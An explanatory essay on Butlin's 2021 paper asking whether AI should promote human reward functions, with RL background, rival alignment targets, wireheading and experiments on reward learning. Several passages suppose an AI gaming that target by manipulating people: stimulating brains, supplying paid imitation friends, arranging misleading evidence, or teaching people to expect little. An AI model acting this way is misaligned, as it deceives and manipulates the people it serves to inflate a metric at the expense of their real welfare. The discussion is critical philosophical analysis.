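# Patrick Butlin on AI Alignment and Human Reward, and Whether Training on Human Feedback Is Adequate

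## Butlin's question and the idea of a human reward function

Patrick Butlin's *AI alignment and human reward* (2021) is a philosophy paper about what powerful AI systems should try to bring about in people's lives. It appears on pages 437–445 of the proceedings of the 2021 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. Butlin is a philosopher of mind and cognitive science who has worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute and Future of Humanity Institute, according to GESDA's 2025 profile *Patrick Butlin*.

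Butlin asks whether AI agents should promote whatever scores highly on human reward functions. "Human reward" here means, roughly, the brain's own scoring of events such as eating or getting hurt, which drives what a person learns to seek and avoid. It does not mean the ratings or points that people give to a machine in training.

Butlin neither endorses the target nor rules it out. In the conference poster for the paper, Butlin argues that a life high in this kind of reward would be "good in important ways", at least if high social reward requires real friends and family. But Butlin also gives three reasons for pessimism, all based on unsettled questions about human psychology, including whether people have reward functions at all.

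### Four ways of valuing something

Butlin starts from the approach of Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who argued in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that powerful machines should learn what people value instead of working from an objective that somebody has written down. Russell compares the way written objectives go wrong to King Midas's wish that everything he touched would turn to gold, which was granted literally. Gabriel (2020) repeats the comparison in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. One technique for learning what people value is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), in which a machine observes behaviour and infers a reward function that would make the behaviour sensible. Butlin imagines a machine that works for society as a whole by studying the values of a large population, combining them somehow and promoting the result.

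That leaves open what the machine should be looking for. People value things in several ways, and Butlin sorts these into four classes.

- **Choices, or dispositions to choose.** Russell's preferences belong here, because Russell treats a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another.
- **Evaluative attitudes.** These include desires, intentions, beliefs that something is good, and preferences in the everyday sense of a comparison that someone makes in their head.
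- **Subpersonal evaluative representations.** These are estimates of how good an action or outcome is that the brain computes and uses, whether or not the person is aware of them.
- **Dispositions to treat stimuli as valuable in cognition.** Butlin's examples are dispositions to take pleasure in things, and reward functions.

A person's choices, desires, learned value estimates and reward function can all favour different things. Suppose someone keeps reaching for her phone at midnight, though she would say, if asked, that she wants to be asleep. Her brain assigns a high value to reaching for the phone because messages from friends have often followed. That estimate depends on her reward function, which includes an unlearned disposition to treat some kinds of contact with other people as good. An AI that promoted her choices would hand her the phone, while one that promoted her desires might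 hide it. One that promoted her reward function would not favour the phone in particular and might try to find her some company at dinner. The choice of alignment target (the thing about people that the AI is meant to learn and promote) therefore makes a practical difference, even before considering whether the AI can hit that target.

### Reward and learned value

To distinguish her brain's estimate from the disposition underneath it, we need some concepts from reinforcement learning (RL), in which a learner finds out by trial which actions lead to the most reward over time. The learner starts in some state, acts, moves to a new state and receives a number, the reward. The reward function is the rule that determines how much reward each state or event gives. The reward signal is the quantity that actually reaches the learner at a given moment and changes what it has learned.

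A learner that looked only at the next reward would do badly, since most good outcomes take some unrewarding steps to reach. Haas gives the example of coffee in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind. Drinking coffee may be rewarding in itself, and grinding the beans almost certainly is not, but grinding still has a high expected value because it leads to coffee. So the learner also keeps a learned value, V(s), for each state s, which estimates the total reward that will follow from s. The reward function fixes the rewards, but the learner has to keep correcting its learned values.

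One widely used way to do the correcting is temporal-difference learning. Its central idea is to compare each guess with the next one, without waiting for the final outcome. Haas illustrates it with weather forecasts: if Monday's forecast gives a 90% chance of rain on Saturday and Tuesday's gives 60%, the forecaster can already mark Monday's down. In symbols, when the learner moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r, it computes an error

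δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

and then makes the update

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ.

The first two terms of the error add the reward just received to the discounted value of the new state, which gives the learner an updated estimate of the previous state's value. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Subtracting the old estimate, V(s), gives the error, and the step size α sets how far that error moves the estimate.

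Suppose an animal hears a sound and then gets food. *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses the same case with a mouse and some cheese. Suppose also that the food gives r = 1, that nothing of interest follows it, so V(s′) = 0, and that α is 0.1. The sound starts with a value of 0.

| Pairing | Value of the sound before | Error δ | Value of the sound after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
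| 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.271 |

The errors shrink as the sound becomes a better predictor, and its value rises towards 1, passing 0.9 at the 22nd pairing. The sound gives no reward itself, so all of its value comes from the food. If the food stops coming after the third pairing, the next error is 0 − 0.271, and the sound's value falls to about 0.244. The animal's circumstances have changed, but its reward function hasn't, since food would still give a reward of 1 if it came.

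In the 1990s, as Haas recounts, researchers found that temporal-difference learning closely describes the firing of dopamine neurons in the mammalian brain. This finding is much of the reason philosophers and neuroscientists now talk about reward functions in people.

### Butlin's definition

Butlin points out that a reward function has two roles in standard RL theory. It defines the best behaviour as whatever earns the most reward, and it describes the feedback the learner gets from its environment. Butlin uses the second role to make sense of reward functions in people.

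In machine learning, a researcher designs the reward and the program receives it as a number. People and other animals perceive stimuli such as tastes, warmth and pain, not reward itself, so their brains have to turn those stimuli into reward. Butlin therefore defines a person's reward function as an "innate disposition to treat stimuli as having values", where the values serve as inputs to learning what is valuable.

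The word "innate" restricts the definition so that it counts the food in the worked example as a reward, but not the sound. Suppose that after the third pairing a light starts to come on just before the sound. The light has no value yet, and no reward arrives between light and sound. But the sound is now worth 0.271, so with γ = 0.9 the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.271 − 0, or about 0.244, and the light gains a little value. The animal has learned from the sound, much as it would have from food. A definition that counted everything an animal treats as valuable while learning would therefore count the sound as a reward too.

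Butlin divides up human life in the same way. Food, sex and some social interactions have positive value in a normal human reward function, and injury and illness have negative value. Ice cream, books, sports and specific friendships are not rewards, because people have to learn to value them. Ice cream is food, but the innate disposition seems to respond to it as food rather than as ice cream. A child who has never encountered ice cream attaches no value to a cone. Eating one delivers the reward that food delivers, and the child then begins to value the cone, the flavour and the sound of the van. Similarly, on this account, people are born disposed to find certain kinds of contact rewarding, and they learn from experience to value a particular friend's company.

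Butlin calls the reward function a person's "most fundamental values" because their other values are learned on the basis of it and depend on circumstances. Someone who grew up without ice cream could have the same reward function as someone who eats it every day. But "fundamental" describes where values come from, so these needn't be the values people care about most. Many people would go hungry for a friend, for example. We therefore need a separate argument to establish whether a life that scored well on the reward function would be a good one.

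Accounts differ on what reward corresponds to in a person. In de Font-Reaulx's terms, Butlin's account is a form of nativism, the view that reward is the innately determined signal that things like food and bodily harm set off. A competing view identifies reward with reaching goals that a person has acquired, such as proving a theorem or seeing one's children flourish. This view fits better with how people describe their own motives, but it has trouble explaining how anyone learns a new ultimate goal, since learning already needs something to aim at. De Font-Reaulx's own proposal separates the two roles that Butlin describes. Reward signals update the mind's estimates, but they do so as evidence about some further quantity, which the mind is trying to maximise. If this is right, it raises a difficulty for the target that Butlin assesses, because an AI that promoted whatever triggers innate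 reward would be giving people evidence of value, which is good only to the extent that it tracks actual value.

### Rival targets

Russell's preferences are the obvious alternative, and a machine can observe the choices people make. But inferring preferences from choices is shaky, because many different reward functions fit any given stretch of behaviour, as Gabriel notes, and picking one takes contestable assumptions about how rational people are. The term "reward function" also has a different meaning in IRL, where it refers to a summary that makes sense of someone's choices. That summary need not match the innate disposition that Butlin means. A machine that watched somebody grind coffee every morning could easily conclude that they enjoy grinding. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that the reward functions people give to machines, whether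 learned or written by hand, often combine what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means.

Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, proposes learned values as the target instead. On this proposal, human values are concepts that abstract over situations in which a person has previously received reward, and the feelings attached to those concepts carry at least part of the value. Butlin classes the proposal as subpersonal. In practice, unlike a reward-function target, it counts ice cream and the particular friend as valued for their own sake. Sotala also gives a good example of why choices alone are not enough to identify values. In one psychological test, a child points at one of two trays and receives the treats on the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats when they know that this will get them two, and it would be perverse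 to infer from that choice that they prefer fewer treats.

Gabriel lists six possible targets: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, the preferences a person would have if rational and informed, interests or well-being, and values. Human reward functions are not on the list. Gabriel favours values, in the form of principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) also rejects preferences as the target. It proposes aligning an AI system with normative standards suited to its social role, such as the standards for a good assistant, rather than with any part of an individual's psychology.

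Most alignment research has not followed any of these critics. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment and scored each against a list of questions about what its authors took values to be. They found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values. They judged that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values and 9% used principles. They also judged that 87% relied on maximising some utility function and 91% did not name a particular group whose values the AI should follow.

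Some of this follows from how they chose the papers. They began with four well-known works, including early papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's judgements of their outputs. They then took papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited those works, sorted them by citation count and kept the ones that dealt seriously with values. A sample chosen this way was bound to focus heavily on preferences and utility, and it contains nothing from the last two years.

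The percentages also make the scoring look more precise than it is. Smart and colleagues put average agreement between raters at around 85%, but the fifteen agreement rates in their table average about 70%. Raters agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defines value, the question behind the 79%. Their Cohen's kappa on that question was only 0.22, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The finding about preferences is more reliable, with 85.5% agreement and a kappa of 0.47.

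For that question, the raters could classify a paper under revealed preferences or prescribed principles, or mark it "not applicable". They had no option for human reward functions. If anyone in the sample was pursuing Butlin's target, their paper is probably among the remaining 9%, or about eight papers.

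## Would a life high in reward be a good life?

Butlin assesses whether a set of a person's values is a good target for an AI by supposing that the AI has hit it. The person's life would then score highly on a metric derived from those values. The set is a good target only if that life would be good for the person living it.

Something can pass this test and still not be a good target, because the test doesn't cover effects on other people. A sadist's values might pass, for example. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, cite sadists and sociopaths as a reason to doubt that AI systems should follow human preferences at all. They allow that a personal assistant whose actions affect only its user might reasonably follow that user's preferences, but they don't accept that a system able to shape the whole future should follow any one person's.

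To apply the criterion we need some idea of what makes a life good, and philosophers disagree about that. Hedonists think it is pleasure, and desire theorists think it is getting what one wants. Objective list theorists think that certain things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Butlin doesn't choose between these theories, but takes a list of goods from a 2016 survey by the philosopher Guy Fletcher and uses it as a rough test:

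- experiential goods: pleasure, happiness and aesthetic experience
- social goods: friendship and virtue
- perfectionist goods: knowledge, achievement, the development of abilities, rational activity, and excellence in play, work and agency

The list is useful even to someone who rejects objective list theory. A hedonist thinks friendship is good only because of the pleasure it brings, but it usually brings pleasure, so a life without friends should worry a hedonist too. Most people also want to have friends, understand things and be good at something. A life that lacks most of the list is therefore probably a bad one on all three theories. We can be less sure that a life with everything on the list is a good one, since the person could still be denied what they most wanted.

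Butlin adds a test based on the Experience Machine, a thought experiment that Robert Nozick published in 1974. The machine stimulates the brain of someone floating in a tank so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend, and she can't tell the difference. Many philosophers judge that her life would not be good. Butlin concludes that we should be wary of any target that would give high scores to simulated experience or direct brain stimulation. This test is less neutral than the list, because a committed hedonist has to say that life in the machine is fine if it's pleasant enough. But it guards against counting something that only looks and feels like friendship, which is an easy mistake to make with a list.

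### What a high-reward life would contain

If an AI arranged someone's life to score highly on a normal human reward function, that person would eat well, have good relationships and suffer little pain or illness. Butlin thinks the person would presumably be happy if the life were good in other ways. Pleasure is harder to assess because its relation to reward is uncertain. If the life lacks anything, Butlin expects it to be perfectionist goods such as knowledge and achievement, since a person can have plenty of food and company without them.

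To fill these gaps, Butlin appeals to intrinsic motivation, which leads people to do things because they find them interesting or enjoyable in themselves. *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) describes some of the evidence for it in animals. Under certain conditions, hungry rats would rather explore unfamiliar spaces than eat, and rats will cross electrified grids to reach new places. Monkeys will press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. In 1950, Harlow, Harlow and Meyer found that rhesus monkeys would work at a mechanical puzzle for many hours, without being offered food or water, until they could unlatch it without error.

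This only helps Butlin if the motivation is innate. If animals explored because exploring had led to food in the past, exploration would be like ice cream, something they had learned to value. Barto gives two reasons to think the motivation is innate. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that exploring leads to other rewards. And a learned reward loses its power unless the original reward keeps following it, but the chance to explore keeps its power even when no other reward follows.

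Jürgen Schmidhuber and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer have proposed that progress in learning is itself rewarding. In their designs, a component of the machine predicts what will happen next, and the machine receives reward when those predictions improve. Say its predictions about a toy are wrong 40% of the time at first and 25% an hour later. The reward depends on the 15-percentage-point drop, not on either error rate. A toy the machine can already predict perfectly gives no reward, because there is no error left to remove. Television static gives none either, because the error never falls. The machine therefore spends its time on things that are hard but learnable, and moves on when it has learned them.

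Rats seem to do something similar. Barto describes a 1957 experiment by Dember, Earl and Paradise, who put rats in a figure-eight runway with horizontal stripes on the walls of one loop and vertical stripes on those of the other. Horizontal stripes look much the same to a rat as it runs, while vertical ones keep changing. Rats that began by preferring the horizontal loop later spent most of their time in the vertical one, but rats that began by preferring the vertical loop rarely switched. When the experimenters paired horizontal stripes with plain walls, the rats moved towards the stripes, so the first result wasn't due to something peculiar about horizontal lines.

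Butlin infers that a high-reward life would involve acquiring knowledge and developing abilities. Butlin suggests, more tentatively, that other rewards might explain other parts of intrinsic motivation, in which case the life would also include achievement and excellence.

I think the first step is plausible, but it doesn't establish everything on Fletcher's list. Learning progress is the improvement in a learner's predictions over their earlier ones, whatever the predictions are about. Someone could make steady learning progress by playing a puzzle game whose levels always got slightly harder, or by studying the history of a made-up kingdom. An AI that promoted this reward efficiently would have little reason to prefer chemistry to either. Barto, unlike Schmidhuber, thinks curiosity is mainly for building reusable skills for controlling the environment. This is closer to the development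 of abilities, which is on Fletcher's list, but someone can also develop these skills by learning to control a game.

In the poster, Butlin doesn't score aesthetic experience or virtue. There is some hope that a life high in reward would include aesthetic experience, because the psychologist Daniel Berlyne argued that people and animals most enjoy things of intermediate novelty, and researchers have applied theories of this kind to music and aesthetics. Virtue looks harder to get this way, because a person who finds praise rewarding gets it for seeming generous, whether or not they are.

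### Whether the friends have to be real

That problem with praise also affects friendship. Butlin's favourable verdict on a high-reward life depends on his assumption that high levels of social reward require real friendships and family relationships, which he doesn't argue for in the poster. If the assumption is false, a high-reward life need not include friendship, which was much of what made it look good.

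Butlin defines a reward function as responding to stimuli, which gives a reason to doubt this supposition. An actor can supply stimuli such as a voice, a smile or a word of praise. The supposition could still be true in practice if imitations were always poor or if people always found out, since learning that a friend was paid to be there would presumably spoil the enjoyment. But then it depends on how good the imitations are, and a powerful AI would be well placed to improve them.

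Even when the friends are real people, an AI that promoted the reward function would have no reason to keep an old friend in someone's life if a new one supplied more of the rewarding contact, because particular friends are learned values on Butlin's account. Most of us would say that the person had lost something, however good the replacement.

### Reward without the events

An electrode might make even the actor unnecessary. Barto says the learner, or "agent", of RL theory is the component inside an animal that learns from reward, and he warns against taking it to mean the whole animal. The agent's environment includes the outside world and also the rest of the animal's body and brain. One part of that internal environment, which Barto calls the critic, turns what is happening into reward signals. A pat on the head or a drink when thirsty can set off a signal, and so can a memory, even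 when nothing is happening outside the animal.

Butlin draws a consequence for alignment that is one of the poster's three reasons for pessimism. If the agent is the inner component, a life is high in reward when that component receives strong reward signals, whether they come from the critic or an electrode. So an AI could produce a high-reward life by brain stimulation. This would be wireheading, or producing the reward signal directly, without the events it normally responds to, and it is what the Experience Machine test is meant to warn against. Barto, writing about motivation rather than alignment, mentions a 1954 study by Olds and Milner in which animals that were not deprived of anything worked enthusiastically for electrical stimulation of the brain.

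Butlin's definition may let us discount reward produced by an electrode. If the reward function assigns values to perceived stimuli, an electrode that bypasses perception produces a signal but no stimulus that the function covers. We could then score a life by its stimuli and ignore the signal. The Experience Machine is harder to exclude because it supplies very good perceptions. We would have to say that the function covers real food and real friends, not the perception of them, and nothing in the psychology of reward obviously supports that.

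De Font-Reaulx's proposal leads to a different answer. It holds that reward signals are evidence about what the mind is really trying to maximise, which de Font-Reaulx calls basic value. The mind learns about basic value from these signals in the way that the brain uses signals from the retina to estimate how far away an object is. The estimate is about the object, not the retina. On this view, a signal from an electrode is like an optical illusion. People who know its source can discount it, and a rational agent of this kind wouldn't seek it out, since that would mean deliberately misleading itself about its own aim. *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, a forum essay, makes a similar case, starting from the observation that people seem to have beliefs about their own values and to learn about them in fairly ordinary ways.

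The proposal explains some familiar behaviour. Someone wants a doughnut, reads that it has 600 calories and wants it less, though they haven't tasted it and so have received no new reward from it. People also regard compulsive phone scrolling as a problem, and can sometimes stop when they think about it. It's hard to see why they would object to scrolling if they were simply maximising the reward signal.

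It also keeps most of the learning theory. Write o for the signal and u for the basic value of a step from state s to state s′ by action a. The learner makes the temporal-difference update with o in place of r. Under standard assumptions its estimates still settle on the right values, provided that the signal is correct on average:

E[o | s, a, s′] = u(s, a, s′).

De Font-Reaulx gives a case where this condition fails. In it, basic value is healthy eating, but the signal responds to sugar. If a sweet snack has a basic value of 0.2 but gives a signal of 1, and nothing else of value follows, the snack's learned value will approach 1, and eating more snacks won't correct it. Only reflection can, as with the doughnut. A rat pressing a lever for brain stimulation presumably can't reflect on where the stimulation comes from.

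This is a good answer for people, because it explains why a sensible person would refuse the electrode, but it creates a problem for Butlin's target. An AI that promoted the reward function could raise the score by arranging misleading evidence. To avoid this, we would have to replace the reward function with basic value as the target, and that might not be a good target either. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value only by its role in steering motivation, and gives the example of Kurt, whose mind aims at holiness even though there may be no such thing. An AI that served Kurt's basic value might have nothing to promote. If it did, we would need to apply Butlin's criterion again to find out whether a holy life would be good for Kurt.

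### What evolution selected for

Another objection is that there is little reason to expect human reward functions to measure how well a life is going. Natural selection shaped them by favoring those that led our ancestors to learn things that helped them survive and reproduce. This objection isn't among the reasons for pessimism in Butlin's poster.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, made the relation between reward and evolution precise. They call a reward function optimal if agents that learn from it achieve the highest expected fitness over some range of environments:

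r* = argmax E[F(h)],

where h is the history of an agent's life under a given reward function and F is the fitness that results. They then searched for such functions by simulation. In one experiment an agent lived on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. It gained a unit of fitness for every time step on which it was not hungry. Water brought no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps, and many of them beat every function that looked only at hunger. The best one was this:

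| Agent's state | Fitness gained | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Fed and thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

The first two rows make sense. Thirst carries a small penalty that sends the agent to the water, and a much larger penalty would have kept it drinking when it should have been eating. The last two rows are odd, because a fed agent gets twice as much reward if it is thirsty. The agent was so rarely in a fed state that Singh and colleagues left those states out when they measured the penalty for thirst, so errors in these numbers probably had little effect on the search. This does no harm in an ordinary lifetime, but a powerful outsider trying to maximise the agent's reward would keep it fed and thirsty. Human reward functions could have similar flaws in situations that our ancestors seldom met, and an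 AI searching for very high scores would be likely to find them.

Another of their experiments gives Butlin more support. Here the agent had to open boxes to get food, and in one version no food appeared for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. The best reward function made opening boxes more rewarding in itself than leaving them shut. The agent played with the boxes from the start and could feed itself as soon as the food arrived, while agents whose reward reflected only fitness had to start learning at that point. This is a reason to expect evolution to produce the kind of innate curiosity that Butlin relies on for the perfectionist goods.

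Like curiosity, comparing rewards with an aspiration level can speed up learning. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan, in *The pursuit of happiness* (2022), gave simulated agents a reward that could combine three parts: the reward from the task itself, that reward minus what the agent had expected, and that reward minus a fixed aspiration level. On a seven-by-seven grid with food in one square, agents that used only the comparison with an aspiration level averaged 2,097 units of task reward over 2,500 steps, compared with 1,322 for agents that used only the task reward. When the experimenters moved the agent to a random square each time it found the food, so that it had to learn the whole grid, the averages were 772 and 383 over 12,500 steps.

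A four-square corridor shows why. The last square contains food worth 1, and the aspiration level is 0.95. Every empty square gives the comparing agent −0.95, so it soon moves on to squares it hasn't tried. When it reaches the food, it gets only 0.05. Dubey and colleagues treat the reward an agent receives as its happiness, though they admit this is simplistic. On that assumption, these agents are better at finding food but less happy.

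Lowering the aspiration level is more troubling for Butlin's target. At a level of −0.1, every empty square gives the agent a reward of 0.1, and it will most likely never discover the food. Dubey and colleagues suggest that people might pick up their aspirations from peers, parents or culture. If so, an AI could raise someone's reward by teaching them to expect little or by surrounding them with people who are worse off. Nothing on Fletcher's list would improve, except perhaps happiness. This concern depends on human reward functions containing such comparisons, and the simulations show only that the comparisons would be useful.

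None of this shows that a high-reward life must be bad. Pain evolved because it protects the body, but it's still good for us to avoid it. Given the evolutionary history of reward, though, we can't assume that it tracks welfare in cases we haven't checked. Pleasure may not reliably track welfare either. *Pleasure and Desire*, a blog post on the philosophy of mind, argues that pleasure and displeasure represent adaptive value and disvalue.

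A stronger argument would be that evolution discredits the target altogether. Dale and Saad examine arguments of this form, which philosophers call evolutionary debunking arguments, though they mostly discuss moral values rather than reward functions. They compare these cases to learning that a pill made you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia. The belief could still be true by luck, but you would no longer have any reason to hold it. Similarly, if natural selection shaped our values and doesn't track what is really valuable, we might have no reason to hold those values.

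The argument could undermine our judgement that a life with plenty of food and company is good. It can't undermine the reward function itself, which isn't a belief and so has no justification to lose. But if it undermines that judgement, it also threatens the judgements that friendship and knowledge are good and that life in the Experience Machine is not, because evolution presumably shaped those too. Someone who uses the argument against Butlin's target would have to explain why it doesn't also undermine these judgements, which serve as the tests. Dale and Saad regard arguments that debunk all our values as the least plausible kind, partly because it can be more reasonable to reject such an argument than to give up so many beliefs. They take narrower arguments more seriously. A narrower argument might, for example, discredit our liking for sugar without discrediting the value we place on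 friendship.

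## Do humans have a reward function? Evidence from experiments

An AI can promote human reward functions only if people have them. Butlin's two remaining reasons for pessimism are that the relation between pleasure and reward is uncertain, and that people may have several reward functions or none.

### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge found that how much an animal wants something can change without changing how much the animal enjoys it. Rats lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter tastes, much as human babies do, so Berridge and colleagues used these reactions to measure enjoyment. In the late 1980s they used a toxin to destroy nearly all the dopamine supply to the striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps control motivation and learning. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding, but they still licked their lips normally when the experimenters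 put sugar in their mouths. Electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus made rats eat more, but they didn't react more positively to sugar. Berridge calls the drive "wanting" and the enjoyment "liking", and puts both words in quotation marks because neither has to be conscious.

Someone who thinks pleasure is reward can accommodate this, because RL theory already distinguishes reward from learned value. Liking might be the reward, and wanting might reflect the learned value. A 2013 experiment by Robinson and Berridge is harder to explain this way. They taught rats to expect a squirt of extremely salty water whenever a certain lever appeared, and the rats learned to back away from the lever. The experimenters then gave the rats drugs that made their bodies crave salt, a state these rats had never been in. The next time the lever appeared, the rats went up to it and nibbled it, before tasting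 any more salt.

A simple temporal-difference learner wouldn't do that. Its experience of the salt had been entirely unpleasant, so the lever's value would have stayed low until it tasted the salt again. The rats seem to have had an unlearned disposition to value salt when they were short of it. That fits Butlin's definition of a reward function rather well, but it means wanting doesn't depend only on past pleasure.

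Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine found a different pattern when rats had to work for food. They trained rats that weren't hungry to press a lever for a food, then made them hungry and tested them with the food supply turned off, so that the rats could learn nothing new from pressing. Hunger made the rats press more only if they had previously eaten that food while hungry. Dickinson and Balleine call this incentive learning, and think the animal learns how much a food is worth in a given state by noticing how good it tastes.

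So a bodily need can make a cue attractive without any new pleasure, but a rat may need to enjoy a food before it will work harder to get it. Pleasure apparently guides learning for some parts of behaviour but not others. We should be careful about applying this to people, since a rat's facial expressions are an indirect measure of pleasure and people can also be told about foods.

Butlin considers three ways pleasure might be related to reward. If pleasure and reward are the same thing, any very pleasant life is a high-reward life, including one spent in an Experience Machine. Butlin points out that this doesn't follow if pleasure is a reward signal, because signals can occur without the thing they normally indicate. It also doesn't follow if pleasure is only one of several kinds of reward, because a pleasant simulated life might lack the others.

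These last two options offer less protection than they seem to. Treating pleasure as a signal helps only if we score a life by its events. In Barto's picture, the learner is a component inside the animal, so a high-reward life requires only strong signals. If pleasure is one kind of reward and the kinds add up, enough pleasure can compensate for a lack of everything else. A life with 9 units of pleasure and no company would score higher than one with 4 units of pleasure and 4 of company.

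In *On Valence*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers compares two theories of what makes an experience pleasant. On one, pleasantness is a command, roughly "more of this!". On the other, which he prefers, it represents something as having adaptive value. Unlike a command, a representation can be false, so on the second theory we could say that the pleasure of a simulated friendship is mistaken and give it no weight.

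### Several learning systems

The difference between approaching a cue and working for food is one reason to think animals have more than one system for learning what to do. Haas describes three systems that researchers commonly distinguish. The Pavlovian system produces unlearned responses, such as licking at water. The habit system repeats actions that have worked before, and the goal-directed system chooses actions by considering their outcomes.

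Outcome devaluation is the standard way to tell habits from goal-directed actions. An experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for sugar pellets, makes the rat ill after it eats the pellets somewhere else, then returns it to the lever with no pellets available. A rat that presses to get pellets should now press less. In a 1982 study by Christopher Adams, rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less, but rats that had made 500 kept pressing even though they no longer wanted to eat the pellets.

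The two-step task is a common equivalent for people. The person chooses between two options, each of which usually leads to its own second screen but sometimes leads to the other one, and can then win money. If a choice leads to the less likely screen and the person wins there, someone relying on habit will repeat the choice, while a planner will switch, since the other option reaches that screen more often. People typically do some of each, which researchers took as evidence for two systems. However, *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* reports that a planner who misunderstands the task can look like a mixture of the two, and that people often misunderstand it.

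Butlin worries that if these systems use different reward functions, humans have no single reward function for an AI to promote. Devaluation experiments alone can't show that the reward functions differ. A habit system and a planning system could share a reward function and still value the pellets differently, because the planning system can work out that the pellets are now bad, while the habit system still reflects what they were worth in training. To show that the reward functions differ, we would need a difference that persists after both systems have had plenty of experience with the new situation.

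### Learning without value

Recent work raises the further possibility that the habit system has no reward function. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained mice to go to a port on one side when they heard mostly low tones and on the other side when they heard mostly high tones. Dopamine signals followed reward in the ventral striatum, as temporal-difference theory predicts, but in the tail of the striatum they followed movement and were larger when the movement was harder to predict from the sound.

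This second signal is an action prediction error. If a mouse goes left after 60% of low sounds, going left produces an error of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Once it goes left 95% of the time, the error is 0.05. The calculation doesn't include reward, and dopamine in the tail did not respond significantly when rewards were larger or smaller than expected. When Greenstreet and colleagues stimulated dopamine release there during choices towards one side, the mice gradually became more likely to make those choices, but they neither sought out nor avoided places where they received the stimulation.

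A system that learns only from this signal can't solve the task. In simulations it kept choosing at random, because it only repeated its own random choices. When combined with a reward-based system, it sped up learning and could gradually take over choices that system had established. This would explain the rats that kept pressing after devaluation, since a habit stored this way contains no information about the pellets.

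Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, found that dopamine in rats reflected errors in predicting neutral cues as well as reward, which also makes dopamine a less reliable guide to reward.

Something similar may happen in people. In *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, Collins (2025) analysed seven datasets from 594 people. In the main task, people learned by trial and error which of three keys was correct for each of two to six pictures. Each picture had two wrong keys, so Collins could check whether people avoided the one they had already tried more often. An RL learner should avoid it, because every "incorrect" lowers that key's value. People avoided it when there were few pictures to remember, but with six pictures the tendency disappeared in four of the five datasets that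 included that many.

The model that fitted best combined working memory, which learns immediately but holds little and forgets quickly, with a slow habit process that strengthens whatever key the person presses. Suppose a wrong key has a strength of 0.3 and the learning rate is 0.1. If the person presses it again and is told "incorrect", an ordinary RL process would lower the strength to 0.27, but the habit process raises it to 0.37. The habit process can't learn the right answers by itself. But if working memory steers people towards good choices often enough, the habit process comes to favour those choices and looks very much like RL.

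Collins also found this pattern among 34 people who completed a version of the task with unreliable feedback. But the tasks were short and simple, and Collins can't rule out a third process that does use RL. Earlier studies that tested people after a delay, when working memory could no longer help, fit RL better.

A larger study of a different task also found that simple RL models miss much of how people choose. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) had 862 people choose repeatedly among four options whose payoffs drifted between 1 and 100 points. The best conventional RL model correctly predicted 60.6% of choices by people it had not been fitted to (chance was 25%). Replacing its equations with neural networks but keeping its structure raised this only to 60.8%. A model with a richer memory of past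 rewards and actions reached 68.3%. People were also more likely to repeat a choice whose payoff had just gone up than one whose payoff had just gone down, whereas a learner that keeps a running average tends to do the reverse.

*AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (2026) examined the same choices using programs written by an AI system. In the rule it found, the latest reward replaces the old value of the chosen option, which is equivalent to setting the learning rate α to 1 in the update described earlier.

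These results are stronger evidence against the gradual averaging in standard RL models than against reward functions. In Collins's model, "correct" still has to count as better than "incorrect" in working memory, and in Eckstein and colleagues' best model, a larger payoff still produces a higher value. Butlin's definition requires people to treat some stimuli as valuable when they learn, but it doesn't specify how they learn. Still, people aren't born valuing points on a screen, so we need to explain how they come to value them.

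### Goals as a source of value

Butlin cites a 2019 article by Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield for the doubt that people have reward functions at all. The article is about how the brain turns a stimulus, such as a taste, into reward. They suggest that the brain compares the animal's current state with a desired one. As Haas explains, the desired state can be a bodily set point, such as an energy level, or a goal a person has adopted, such as getting married or going to graduate school. On this view, reward is a by-product of measuring the distance to the desired state.

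In a simple version with a goal g, a person who moves from state x to state x′ receives

r = |g − x| − |g − x′|.

Suppose the goal is 10 units of energy and a meal provides 3. For someone who has 6 units, the meal reduces the distance to the goal from 4 to 1, which gives a reward of 3. For someone who already has 9, it increases the distance from 1 to 2, which gives a reward of −1. This is how a person can enjoy a meal when hungry but find the same meal unpleasant soon after eating.

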